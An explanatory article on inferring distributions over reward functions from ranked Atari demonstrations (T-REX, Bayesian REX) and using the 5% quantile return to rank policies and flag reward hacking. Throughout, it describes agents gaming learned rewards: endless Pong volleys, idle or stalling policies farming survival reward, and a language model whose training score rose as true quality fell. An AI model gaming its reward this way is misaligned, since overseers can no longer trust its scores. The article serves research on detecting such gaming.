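# Using uncertainty about inferred rewards to rank policies and flag reward hacking

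## The problem: a high score under a learned reward may not be real

Inverse reinforcement learning methods estimate a reward function from examples of behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, and a training algorithm can search for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Engineers use these methods when they can show or recognise what they want but can't write it down as a formula. Because the learned reward function is an estimate, behaviour can score very well under it and still be something the person who supplied the examples would reject.

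One proposed safeguard is to keep many reward functions that all fit the examples and check how a given behaviour scores under each. Its best-known tests use Atari video games, which suit the purpose because researchers can hide each game's built-in score during learning and compare the estimate with it afterwards.

### Learning from ranked games of Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and gains points for each brick the ball breaks. A *state* is what the program receives at one moment (in the Atari work, the last four screen frames). A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state: move left, move right, release the ball, do nothing. One play-through is an *episode*, and the total reward it collects is the *return*. Since games and policies can both involve chance, researchers judge a policy by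 its expected return, the average over many episodes:

$$V_R^\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big]$$

Here π is the policy, R the reward function, s_t the state at step t, and γ a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less.

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a high expected return under a known reward R. Inverse reinforcement learning infers R from *demonstrations*, which are recordings of a person or program playing. Most earlier methods looked for a reward that made the demonstrations close to optimal. This limits the learner to the demonstrator's level, which is a problem if the demonstrator plays badly.

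Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, got round this by using a ranking as well. They took twelve games of Breakout from a partly trained program, the best of which scored 32 points and the average 14.5, and put them in order from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to give each screen a number, so that the better game of a pair has the larger total. It models the probability that game j ranks above game i as

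$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)} + e^{R(\tau_j)}}$$

where R(τ) is the sum of the predicted rewards over recording τ. If the two totals are equal, the model gives the observed ranking a probability of one half; if the better game leads by 2, the probability is 0.88. Training widens the gaps in the direction of the rankings. (In practice the network compares short snippets of most games, Breakout included, and the researchers black out the score on the screen.) A policy trained on the resulting reward averaged 221 points, about seven times the best game in the demonstrations.

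### Why the demonstrations leave so much open

Several different rewards could put twelve mediocre games of Breakout in roughly the right order. In the better games the program broke more bricks, so a reward that gives points for every brick would rank them correctly. The program probably also kept the ball in play for longer in those games, so a reward for each moment of survival might do nearly as well. So would a reward that gives points for lower bricks and deducts them for upper ones, because the program never got through to the top rows. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) points out that these demonstrations do not give enough evidence to rule out the possibility that only the lower layers should be hit.

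The general problem predates the Atari work. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the simplest case, in which a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal and so fits any demonstration. Rankings rule out the all-zero reward, because it gives equal totals to games that are ranked differently. But the formula above depends only on the difference between two totals, so two rewards that give the same differences fit the data equally well.

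More data helps only up to a point. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that even infinitely many demonstrations or comparisons can leave several rewards compatible with the data. They add that this ambiguity is harmless when every compatible reward leads to the same outcome in use. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change how policies rank. But not knowing whether upper bricks count for or against the player is harmful, because the answer determines whether a strong policy looks excellent or terrible. A single ranked game that reached the top rows could settle that question, but the twelve demonstrations don't include one.

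### What training does to a single estimate

Suppose a researcher takes the best-fitting reward and trains a policy on it anyway. Write the estimate as the true reward plus an error:

$$\hat{R}(s) = R^*(s) + e(s)$$

A good fit to the demonstrations is evidence that the error is small, or at least doesn't change the ranking, in states the demonstrator visited. Training moves the policy towards states where the learned reward is large, some because the true reward is large and others because the error is. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same mechanism in language models, where optimisation concentrates on the places where the estimate is wrong and also moves the policy towards outputs that were rare or absent in the data. An estimate can therefore be accurate on average over everything anyone has checked and still be a poor training objective.

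In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to play the Atari game Pong using a reward learned only from comparisons collected at the beginning of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. They attributed this to the shift in the states the agent visited as it learned.

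Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, froze the reward models from their successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted return rose while the game score plummeted. The same reward models had supported good play in the original runs, where new comparisons kept arriving during training and could correct a loophole soon after the agent found it. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen. A reward model learned from a fixed set of ranked demonstrations gets no new feedback either, so one should expect exploitation there too.

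This failure is called *reward hacking*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) defines it as the case where optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance under the true reward, but this definition doesn't specify how poor the performance must be. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it as the case where the stand-in correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, but optimising the stand-in produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy had.

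With the demonstrator as the base policy, this works well for Breakout. A policy with a huge predicted return and a game score of zero counts as reward hacking. A policy that scores 100 when the inferred reward predicted the equivalent of 400 doesn't count, because it is still a large improvement on the demonstrator. A policy that scores badly under both rewards doesn't count either.

The definition also concerns the policy, and a wrong reward function does not always produce a bad policy. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a small grid world where the learned reward differed significantly from the true reward after the layout changed, but policies trained on the two rewards had almost identical returns.

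### Keeping many rewards instead of one

If many reward functions fit the demonstrations, one can keep a range of them instead of choosing one. The *reward posterior* is a probability distribution over reward functions given the demonstrations and rankings, with more weight on rewards that explain the rankings well. The proposal is to draw a large sample of rewards from this distribution, compute a policy's expected return under each, and distrust the policy if its score depends heavily on which reward is right.

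This invented example uses the three rewards above, with survival worth 0.03 points per step, to score two demonstrations and three new policies.

| Behaviour | Every brick +1 | Lower bricks +1, upper −1 | Survival | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demonstration: 5 lower bricks, 200 steps | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Better demonstration: 25 lower bricks, 800 steps | 25 | 25 | 24 | 24.7 | 24 |
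| Steady policy: 35 lower bricks, 1,000 steps | 35 | 35 | 30 | 33.3 | 30 |
| Strong policy: 50 lower and 50 upper bricks, 3,000 steps | 100 | 0 | 90 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Idle policy: no bricks, 7,000 steps | 0 | 0 | 210 | 70.0 | 0 |

All three rewards put the better demonstration above the weak one, so that ranking can't be used to choose between them. But they score the new policies differently. The idle policy never loses the ball because it never releases it (Brown, Coleman and colleagues used a do-nothing policy of this kind as a test). It ranks first by the average of the three rewards, but it scores well below the steady policy by the lowest of the three.

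With thousands of sampled rewards, the lowest score is a poor guide because a single highly unusual reward can determine it. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an early form of the proposal, Brown and Niekum (2017) make this objection to absolute worst-case bounds, which depend on adversarial rewards that are highly unlikely given the demonstrations. They instead use a near-worst case over plausible rewards. Their motivating example is a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. If the bound on how far the robot falls short of the best policy is too loose, it should ask for more demonstrations before lifting the patient. The Atari work uses the *5% quantile return*, the value that 5% of the predicted returns fall below, alongside the *mean return* over all the sampled rewards. The *posterior spread*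 is how widely the predicted returns vary.

Protection against reward hacking requires a deliberately pessimistic summary of the distribution over rewards, one that looks at its low end. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) examines one standard way of averaging over an uncertain reward, in which the exponential of the reward sets how likely an output is to count as optimal. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, high possible rewards raise the average more than low ones reduce it, so uncertainty makes an output look better.

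*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to scale methods that infer a distribution over rewards to higher-dimensional settings. It argues for keeping a posterior because doing so supports robust policies and better-targeted requests for data.

### Doubt about the reward and luck in the game

Posterior spread is easy to confuse with the more familiar variation in a policy's score from game to game. One of the policies that Brown, Coleman and colleagues trained for the shooting game Beam Rider averaged about 5,500 points over 30 games, with a standard deviation of about 2,100. That variation comes from chance in the game and in the policy's own choices, and it would exist even if we knew the true reward exactly.

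The proposal deals with this by first computing the policy's expected return under each sampled reward, which averages out luck across games, and then comparing the expected returns across rewards. Playing more games improves the estimate of each expected return, but only more evidence about the reward, such as another ranked demonstration, can show whether upper bricks are good or bad.

The 5% quantile return therefore doesn't measure how a policy performs in its worst 5% of games. A policy that usually plays well but collapses in one game out of twenty could still have a respectable 5% quantile return if the sampled rewards all value its average behaviour highly. Such collapses would matter a great deal for a hospital robot, so they need a separate check.

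### Ranking policies and flagging exploitation

A researcher might want to use a table like the one above to rank several policies and decide which to use, or to flag a single policy as getting its high score by exploiting the inferred reward. Brown, Coleman and colleagues propose their method for both, but they are more cautious about flagging, calling it "a potential way to detect reward hacking".

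Someone who ranks policies by their lowest scores in the table will pick the steady policy over the strong one, which gives up some points but does no harm. Flagging, however, requires a correct judgment about the individual policy, and it needs a cut-off, which ranking does not. A *false alarm* is a flag on a policy that is good under the true reward, and a *miss* is a failure to flag one that exploits the inferred reward.

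A method that ranks policies well may also still fail to flag reward hacking. Policies saved later in ordinary training tend to break more bricks and survive longer, as happened across the demonstrations, so even the survival reward could rank them correctly. Its flaw appears only with a policy that survives without breaking bricks, which is the kind of policy that training on the survival reward would produce.

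Policies that truly outperform the demonstrations are the hardest to distinguish from reward hacking, because they usually do things the demonstrator did not. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. In Q\*bert, its policy averaged over 32,000 points, against 800 for the best demonstration, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. Nothing like this appears in the demonstrations, and the learned reward tracked the true score poorly in that game. Both are signs of reward hacking, even though the policy did earn a high true score.

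Improvement can give way to exploitation within a single training run. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained against written marking criteria in medicine. The training score and a separate measure of true quality rose together until around step 240, when true quality peaked at 31.2%. True quality then fell while the training score kept climbing to 72%, so the decline was not visible from the training score alone.

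Distance from the demonstrations therefore cannot serve as the flag, and whether posterior spread does better is an open question. In the invented table, the lowest score drops to zero for the idle policy, as it should, but also for the strong policy, which is the best of the three under the game's real rules. The ranked games included none that reached the top rows and none in which the ball never moved, so scores for both kinds of game could vary across the plausible rewards.

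## Sampling reward functions from ranked demonstrations

The invented Breakout table used three rewards picked by hand. A real check needs thousands, drawn from the reward posterior. Bayes' rule gives the proportions:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

The prior P(R) is how plausible a reward R is before anyone looks at the demonstrations D. The likelihood P(D | R) is how probable those demonstrations would be if R were the true reward. Almost all the computing time is spent calculating the likelihood.

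### Why the older method solves the game for every reward

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2007, assumes a demonstrator who usually picks good actions and sometimes picks worse ones. The probability of action a in state s is

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

Here Q\*(s,a) is the expected return, under reward R, of taking action a and then acting optimally. β measures how reliable the demonstrator is, from acting at random when β is zero to nearly always taking the best action when β is high. Multiplying these probabilities over every recorded action gives the likelihood.

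The slow part is "playing perfectly". Working out how good it is to move the paddle left under some reward requires knowing the best continuation, which requires solving the whole game for that reward. A sampler tries a new reward at every step, so it has to solve the game again each time. Brown and colleagues estimate that a single sample for an Atari game would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor, and at that rate 100,000 samples would take over a century.

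The method works on small problems, and people still use it for them. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, ran it on a 10×10 grid to sort 20 demonstrations by which of two experts had produced them. Each likelihood evaluation included 100 rounds of planning, and one run took a little over two minutes. When they split the work across eight processors, a shorter run finished almost five times faster, but the sorting accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.14 (on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They attribute the drop to the step that merges the processors' results, which could presumably be fixed. Even then, a fivefold speed-up would only shorten a task that takes a century to about 20 years.

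### A likelihood that only compares totals

Bayesian REX, the method of Brown and colleagues, drops the action model and uses the ranking formula from T-REX, with β added:

$$P(D, \mathcal{P} \mid R) = \prod_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{P}} \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}$$

The set 𝒫 lists the ranked pairs, with game j better than game i. The likelihood follows the Bradley–Terry model. Evaluating it only requires adding up the predicted reward over each recorded game and comparing the totals, with no planning or new games. The ranking can be partial, and it can come from a person or from the order in which a learner produced the games. In the Atari experiments, the researchers ranked the games by their true scores.

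In this formula, β sets how much to trust the labels. Suppose that, under some reward function, the higher-ranked game in a pair scores 2 more than the other. With β at 0.1, the observed label has a probability of 0.55, so the pair is barely evidence for or against that reward function. The probability rises to 0.88 with β at 1 and 0.99995 with β at 5. If a reward function instead scores the higher-ranked game 2 lower, the label's probability with β at 5 is only 0.00005, which almost rules out that reward function.

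The experiments used a β of 1 for Atari and 50 for small grids. A value can't be carried over from one problem to another, because the effect of β depends on the size of the total rewards, which depends on the length of the games and the scale of the features.

A full ranking of twelve games gives 66 pairs, and the formula multiplies all 66 probabilities as if each pair were a separate judgment. But the 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 55, so including every pair makes the posterior more concentrated than 11 judgments would justify, much as raising β would.

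### Features first, weights afterwards

If a sampler could change every parameter of T-REX's neural network, it would have to run every frame of every demonstration through the network again for each new reward. Bayesian REX splits the reward into two parts:

$$R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$$

The encoder φ turns the last four screen frames into 64 numbers, the features. The vector w holds 64 weights, one per feature. The researchers train the encoder first and then freeze it, so the sampler changes only w. The predicted total for a game becomes

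$$R(\tau) = w^\top \Phi_\tau, \qquad \Phi_\tau = \sum_{s \in \tau} \phi(s)$$

A program can compute the twelve vectors Φ once and store them. After that, each new reward costs 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. If the games lasted 1,000 frames each, the full network would need 12,000 passes per reward. (The same trick makes it cheap to score a policy from its feature counts, which the next section takes up.)

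With this design, no sampled reward can respond to something the encoder leaves out. The likelihood also depends on the weights w only through the differences between the stored vectors. Twelve games give at most 11 independent differences and w has 64 dimensions, so the rankings provide no evidence about w in at least 53 independent directions. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a model of the same form, which it uses to learn a person's priorities from choices between pairs of AI outputs.

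This explains much of the posterior spread. The rankings limit how far a policy's predicted return can vary if its features resemble those of the ranked games, but little besides the prior limits the variation if its features lie mostly in the other 53 directions. A wide spread is therefore a sign that the policy is unlike the demonstrations, but the policy could be either better or worse.

### What the encoder learns

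The encoder trains on the same twelve games, using five tasks at once. Four are *self-supervised*, meaning the right answers come from the recordings.

| Task | What the network predicts | What this encourages the features to record |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | The action taken between two successive states | The player's own movement |
| Forward dynamics | The next features, given the action, for five steps | Short-term changes in the game |
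| Temporal distance | How many steps separate two states of one game | Long-term progress |
| Autoencoder | The original frames, from the 64 features | A little of everything on screen |
| Ranking | Which of two snippets is from the better game | Whatever separates good play from bad |

Every task except the autoencoder uses a single layer to make its prediction from the features. The reward will be a weighted sum of those features, and this design pushes the encoder to store information in a form that such a sum can use. For most games, training is one pass through 60,000 pairs of 50- to 100-frame snippets.

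Brown and colleagues plotted the features over a game of Breakout. Encouragingly, breaking a brick often produced a small spike. Many features also seemed to track elapsed time, which the temporal distance task rewards. A weighted sum of such features can easily reward staying alive as long as possible, and a no-op policy exploits that reward.

To see which tasks mattered, the researchers trained encoders on the ranking task alone, on the self-supervised tasks alone, and on all five tasks. For each encoder, they sampled rewards and trained two policies, one on the average of the samples and one on the most probable sample. The table gives the true game scores of the two policies, lower score first.

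| Game | Ranking only | Self-supervised only | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,817 / 4,276 | 144 / 180 | 5,505 / 5,870 |
| Breakout | 390 / 410 | 360 / 367 | 391 / 393 |
| Enduro | 473 / 479 | 0 / 0 | 135 / 488 |
| Seaquest | 671 / 675 | 674 / 683 | 606 / 735 |
| Space Invaders | 1,396 / 1,482 | 391 / 396 | 961 / 1,119 |

The ranking task matters most. Without it, the policies score nothing in Enduro and almost nothing in Beam Rider. Adding the self-supervised tasks raises scores a lot in Beam Rider and lowers them in Space Invaders. In Enduro, it barely changes the better policy's score and makes the other policy much worse. The researchers count three wins out of five for the combination, but one of those is Enduro, where the difference between 488 and 479 is well within the game-to-game variation.

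These scores measure how well a policy plays after training on the sampled rewards, not whether the extra tasks make the posterior better at ranking policies or exposing exploitation, which is why a user of the safeguard would want those tasks.

### Running the sampler

The sampler generates a *Markov chain*, a sequence of weight vectors in which each step proposes a small random change to the current vector. It accepts or rejects each proposed change using the Metropolis–Hastings rule, so that, given enough steps, the chain visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

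1. Start from a random weight vector of length 1.
2. Propose a new vector by adding Gaussian noise to each weight (standard deviation 0.005 in most games) and rescaling the result to length 1.
3. Multiply the likelihood of the new vector by its prior, and divide by the same product for the current vector.
4. If this ratio is 1 or more, move to the new vector. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio. If the chain doesn't move, record the current vector again.
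5. Repeat for 200,000 steps, discard the first 5,000 because they depend on the arbitrary starting point, and keep every 20th vector of the rest.

This leaves 9,750 sampled rewards. Fixing the length of w at 1 matters because doubling all the weights has the same effect on the likelihood as doubling β. Without a fixed length, predicted returns would be huge under some sampled rewards just because their weights were large, and returns under different rewards would not be comparable.

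The prior is flat over all weight vectors of length 1 that give the worst-ranked demonstration a total reward of zero or more, and zero for all other vectors. Brown and colleagues added this reward condition so that the sampled rewards would work well for training policies. The formula printed in the paper would exclude every reward, since it requires an exponential to be negative, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.

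They argue that the prior merely shifts the range of predicted returns, since adding a constant to every game's total doesn't change the ranking likelihood. That argument doesn't quite fit this reward, because a weighted sum has no free constant to add to each game, and a constant added to every frame would change long games more than short ones. The condition also excludes some rewards, including any that subtract so much per frame that the worst game has a negative return. It therefore somewhat favours rewards for staying alive.

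With 66 labels, 100,000 steps took about five minutes on a laptop CPU, so a full run of 200,000 should take about ten. This excludes training the encoder, which the researchers did separately on a GPU.

### How the two methods compare on small grids

The methods can be compared directly only where the older one can run. Brown and colleagues used 100 random 6×6 grids in which the true reward was a weighted sum of four known features. They found the best policy for the average sampled reward and measured how far its true return fell short of the best possible. Lower numbers are better, and the column headings give the number of demonstrations.

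| Method and demonstrations | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, optimal | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, random but ranked | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Older method, random | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal, ranked above random ones | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

Bayesian REX learned about as much from ten ranked random walks as the older method did from ten perfect demonstrations. It did badly with only two walks, because they provide a single comparison. The older method did poorly on random walks because it assumes its demonstrations are nearly optimal. A variant that can learn from both good and bad examples did better, but its lowest loss with 20 demonstrations was still 0.843, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

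Bayesian REX does worse than the older method when all the demonstrations are optimal. The researchers then had to generate random walks and rank them below the demonstrations, and with 30 demonstrations its loss was more than five times that of the older method. This is probably because each comparison is between perfect play and random play, and many different rewards rank those two correctly. The older method, by contrast, learns from every individual action. Demonstrations for Bayesian REX should therefore include mediocre games as well as good ones.

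The grids were an easy test because the method was given the right features and correct rankings. The experiment also evaluated only the resulting policy, so it gives no evidence on whether the spread of the sampled rewards was right.

### Settings that can go wrong

It is easy to choose a bad step size without noticing. A vector of length 1 with 64 entries has entries of typical size 0.125, so noise of 0.005 changes each by about 4%. In directions where the rankings provide no evidence, the chain wanders at random over the sphere of possible weights. If every proposal is accepted, it needs roughly 2,500 steps to produce one independent draw in those directions. The 195,000 steps after the start-up period would then be equivalent to fewer than 80 independent draws, even though the program stores 9,750 vectors, and the lowest 5% would rest on about four independent draws.

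An earlier version of the work offers some reassurance, but less than it seems to. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, plotted three weights over a Breakout run and judged that the chain was moving rapidly through their range. That version made the absolute values of 65 weights add up to 1, so a typical weight was only about 0.015, and the same noise of 0.005 was a third of it. The 2020 version changed the scaling and kept the step size, which makes each step about eight times smaller relative to the weights. (For Seaquest the researchers did raise it to 0.05.)

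The practical test is to run several chains from different random starts and compare the mean return and 5% quantile return they give for each policy. If the chains disagree by more than the gap between two policies, the ranking of those policies isn't reliable yet. Steps that are too large make the sampler reject nearly every proposal and store the same vector repeatedly. Katupilla and Lakshminath tried steps from 0.001 to 0.1 on their grid. The smallest gave the largest error in the recovered weights, which they attributed to the chain moving slowly.

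Overfitted features are harder to detect, because the sampled rewards can rank all the demonstrations correctly and still be wrong about other behavior. Brown and Niekum trained their encoder on the ranking task alone. In Beam Rider, the policy trained on the average sampled reward had a predicted mean return of 97 and a 5% quantile return of 61. Checkpoint policy D, partly trained on the true game score, had a predicted mean of 21 and a 5% quantile of 10. The true scores were 879 for the first policy and 2,619 for D. The worse policy's 5% quantile was therefore far above the better policy's mean, and more sampling would not have helped. Brown and Niekum suspected overfitting after seeing poor rankings in some games, and proposed the self-supervised tasks as a remedy.

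Since the encoder and the weights both learn from the same twelve games, a good fit to those games is weak evidence that the sampled rewards are right. It would be better to keep two or three ranked games out of both stages and check whether the sampled rewards rank them correctly. This noticeably shrinks an already small training set, but a user who can't spare three games probably has too few to trust the result.

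The share of ranked pairs that each sampled reward orders correctly is useful for checking β and the labels. If the share is not much above half, β is too low or the features can't express the ranking. If nearly all the sampled rewards get the same pair wrong, that label should be rechecked. When β is too high, the chain tends to get stuck, and chains from different starting points may settle in different places.

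If β is unknown, a low guess is probably safer than a high one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports tests of the older, action-based likelihood on grids where the assumed β differed from the demonstrator's, and underestimating it slightly did less harm than overestimating it. The same may hold for rankings, since a low β leaves more rewards plausible. Shen and colleagues avoid guessing β by sampling it along with the weights.

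### Newer ways to sample rewards

Shen and colleagues keep the ranking likelihood and the weighted sum but switch to the No-U-Turn Sampler. It uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves in promising directions, which helps with the slow wandering described above. They applied it to 16 to 29 named quality measures for radiology summaries, image captions and short stories. In a test with simulated users, intervals designed to contain the true weight 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. The simulated users followed the model's assumptions exactly, so the test checks the computation but not how well the model describes real people.

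Their prior would not suit Atari because it requires every weight to be positive. That makes sense when each measure is something a reader might want, but the sign of a learned feature is arbitrary. The sampler should work in Bayesian REX with little change, though it would need some care at the prior's cut-off.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* goes back to the older likelihood and removes the repeated planning. Getting from a reward to Q\* means solving the game, but getting from Q\* to the reward takes one line:

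$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

The method therefore learns a distribution over Q\* and derives the rewards from it. A neural network outputs a mean and standard deviation for each action's value, along with how strongly the values of different actions vary together. Ordinary gradient training adjusts this distribution to explain the demonstrated actions while staying close to the prior. The method doesn't use a Markov chain, and it trains the image encoder along with everything else instead of freezing it beforehand.

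On 100 random 8×8 grids, the new method's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 52% for an earlier fast method. The new method was weaker in the unfavourable tail of the posterior, which a pessimistic check relies on. The researchers trained policies to do well under the worst 10% of sampled rewards and scored them against a slow, accurate sampler, on a scale where a random policy's true return is 0 and the best possible is 100. In that worst 10%, policies based on the new method's posterior scored 50, compared with 62 for those based on the accurate sampler's posterior.

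At larger scale, the method matched expert play in lunar landing and highway driving simulations. A leading method that learns a single estimate scored 20.0 in Pong and 740 in Space Invaders, while this one scored 19.7 and 701. For the Atari games, it learned from 20 games by a near-optimal player, which is a much easier starting point than a dozen poor games. It also cannot use a ranking. The Atari tests didn't measure whether the intervals were accurate, and none of the experiments included a policy that exploits the inferred reward.

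On the grids, a pessimistic check would have raised a false alarm and rejected the truly optimal policy, even with almost perfect sampling. Under the accurate sampler's posterior, that policy averaged −4 over the worst 10% of sampled rewards, barely better than a random policy's −17, while a policy trained on the posterior's average reward got 60. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 states, and the optimal policy did not avoid the others, where the posterior still allowed for negative rewards.

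## Turning reward samples into a ranking of policies

The sampler leaves behind thousands of weight vectors, one for each plausible reward function. Scoring a policy under all of them would be slow if each reward needed its own set of games. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, one set of games is enough, because a policy's expected return then depends only on its feature counts, the expected sum of each feature over an episode. Brown and colleagues estimate these by playing the policy C times, adding up the features in each game τ_i, and averaging:

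$$\Phi_\pi \approx \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\phi(s)$$

In the Atari study, C was 100 for every policy. The expected return under a reward with weights w is the weighted sum of these counts. If the N sampled weight vectors are the rows of a matrix W, one multiplication gives the return under every sampled reward:

$$V = W\,\Phi_\pi$$

The mean return is the average of the N numbers in V, and the 5% quantile return is the number 5% of the way up when they are sorted from lowest to highest. If the posterior is right, the true return has a 95% probability of being above this quantile, so Brown and colleagues treat it as a 95% confidence lower bound. Computing V for 9,750 rewards and 64 features takes 624,000 multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second.

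Sampling more rewards does not reduce errors in the feature counts. In Beam Rider, one policy's score varied from game to game by about 38% of its average, so 100 games would estimate that average to within about 4%. Rare events are more of a worry. If a policy does something disastrous in one game out of 200, there is a 61% chance that it happens in none of the 100 games and is therefore missing from the feature counts.

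### A posterior small enough to check by hand

Suppose a shooting game has two features, steps alive and hits, and the posterior contains only three reward functions. All three give 1 point per hit. The first also gives 0.05 points per step alive and has probability 0.6, the second gives 0.02 and has probability 0.3, and the third subtracts 0.05 and has probability 0.1. The true reward, which the researcher doesn't know, gives 1 point per hit and nothing for steps alive.

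Honest play lasts 100 steps and scores 10 hits. A stalling policy dodges for 1,000 steps and never fires.

| Policy | +0.05 per step | +0.02 per step | −0.05 per step | Mean | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (100 steps, 10 hits) | 15 | 12 | 5 | 13.1 | 5 |
| Stalling (1,000 steps, 0 hits) | 50 | 20 | −50 | 31 | −50 |

The reward that penalises time holds 10% of the probability and gives both policies their lowest return, so each policy's 5% quantile is its return under that reward. The stalling policy has a higher mean but a much lower 5% quantile, and this disagreement is the warning sign. Stalling for ten times as long would multiply its mean and quantile by ten, to 310 and −500, so a more extreme version of the exploit is easier to detect.

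### Fixing the scale of the weights

Multiplying both weights of the time-penalising reward by ten, to −0.5 per step and 10 per hit, does not change how it ranks policies. But honest play now earns 50 under this reward and stalling earns −500, so the means become 17.6 for honest play and −14 for stalling. The ranking by mean has reversed, although each of the three rewards still ranks the two policies in the same order.

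The fixed length of the weight vectors in Bayesian REX prevents this. In their 2017 paper, Brown and Niekum made the absolute values of the weights add up to 1 instead. They bounded a policy's *loss*, the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible return, and without a fixed scale that loss could be any number from zero to infinity. (The weights in the table above are unnormalised, but their lengths are within 0.2% of 1, so normalising them would change almost nothing.)

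Even with a fixed length, the units of the learned features are arbitrary. If the encoder produced one feature on a scale ten times larger, the same weight on that feature would have ten times the effect on the returns. Part of any posterior spread therefore comes from how the encoder scales its outputs.

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get round the problem by dividing the loss by the gap between the best policy and a random one:

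$$\text{normalised loss} = \frac{V^*_R - V^\pi_R}{V^*_R - V^{\text{random}}_R}$$

A value of 0 means the policy is as good as possible and 1 means it is no better than random, whatever the scale of the reward. Computing this value requires finding the best policy for every sampled reward, which is infeasible for Atari. A second measure, the percentage improvement over a known policy, needs only feature counts. However, it becomes unstable when the known policy's return is close to zero, and its sign flips when that return is negative.

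Brown and colleagues faced the scale problem when they compared Bayesian REX with five separately trained T-REX networks, whose outputs had no common scale. They subtracted each network's average prediction for one weak policy from all of that network's predictions. This removes a constant offset but not a difference in scale. They also seem to have pooled the returns of individual games, which mixes randomness in the game with uncertainty about the reward. The subtraction makes every network's average for the weak policy exactly 0, so the 5% quantile of −119.5 that they report for that policy in Beam Rider can only come from randomness in the game.

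### How accurate is the quantile?

Even with a perfect posterior, a quantile from a finite sample is only an estimate. Brown and Niekum add a margin for this. Since they work with losses, the bad outcomes are at the top of the list, and they look for an upper bound on the 0.95 quantile. Each independent sample has a 95% chance of falling below the true quantile, so the number that do so follows a binomial distribution. For N samples sorted in ascending order, they take the one at position

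$$k = \Big\lceil N\alpha + z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\rceil$$

α is the quantile level, and 1 − δ is the confidence that the chosen value is at or above the true quantile. z is the standard normal quantile for that confidence, 1.645 for 95%. With 1,000 samples, α = 0.95 and 95% confidence, the formula gives 950 + 1.645 × 6.89 − 0.5 = 960.8, which rounds up to the 961st value. For returns the order is reversed, so the same margin means using the 40th-lowest return instead of the 50th-lowest, which a plain 5% quantile would use.

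The formula is an approximation and gives slightly less than the intended 95% confidence. Trinh and colleagues use an exact binomial count, which gives 94.0% confidence for the 961st value and first passes 95% at the 962nd. The difference is trivial with 1,000 samples but matters with a few dozen.

Bayesian REX uses the plain quantile with no margin. If its 9,750 samples were independent, the missing margin would hardly matter, because the correction would only move the estimate from the 488th-lowest return to the 453rd-lowest. But a slow Markov chain can produce hundreds of low returns during a single visit to a region where a policy does badly, and the formula counts them as hundreds of pieces of evidence when they are really one.

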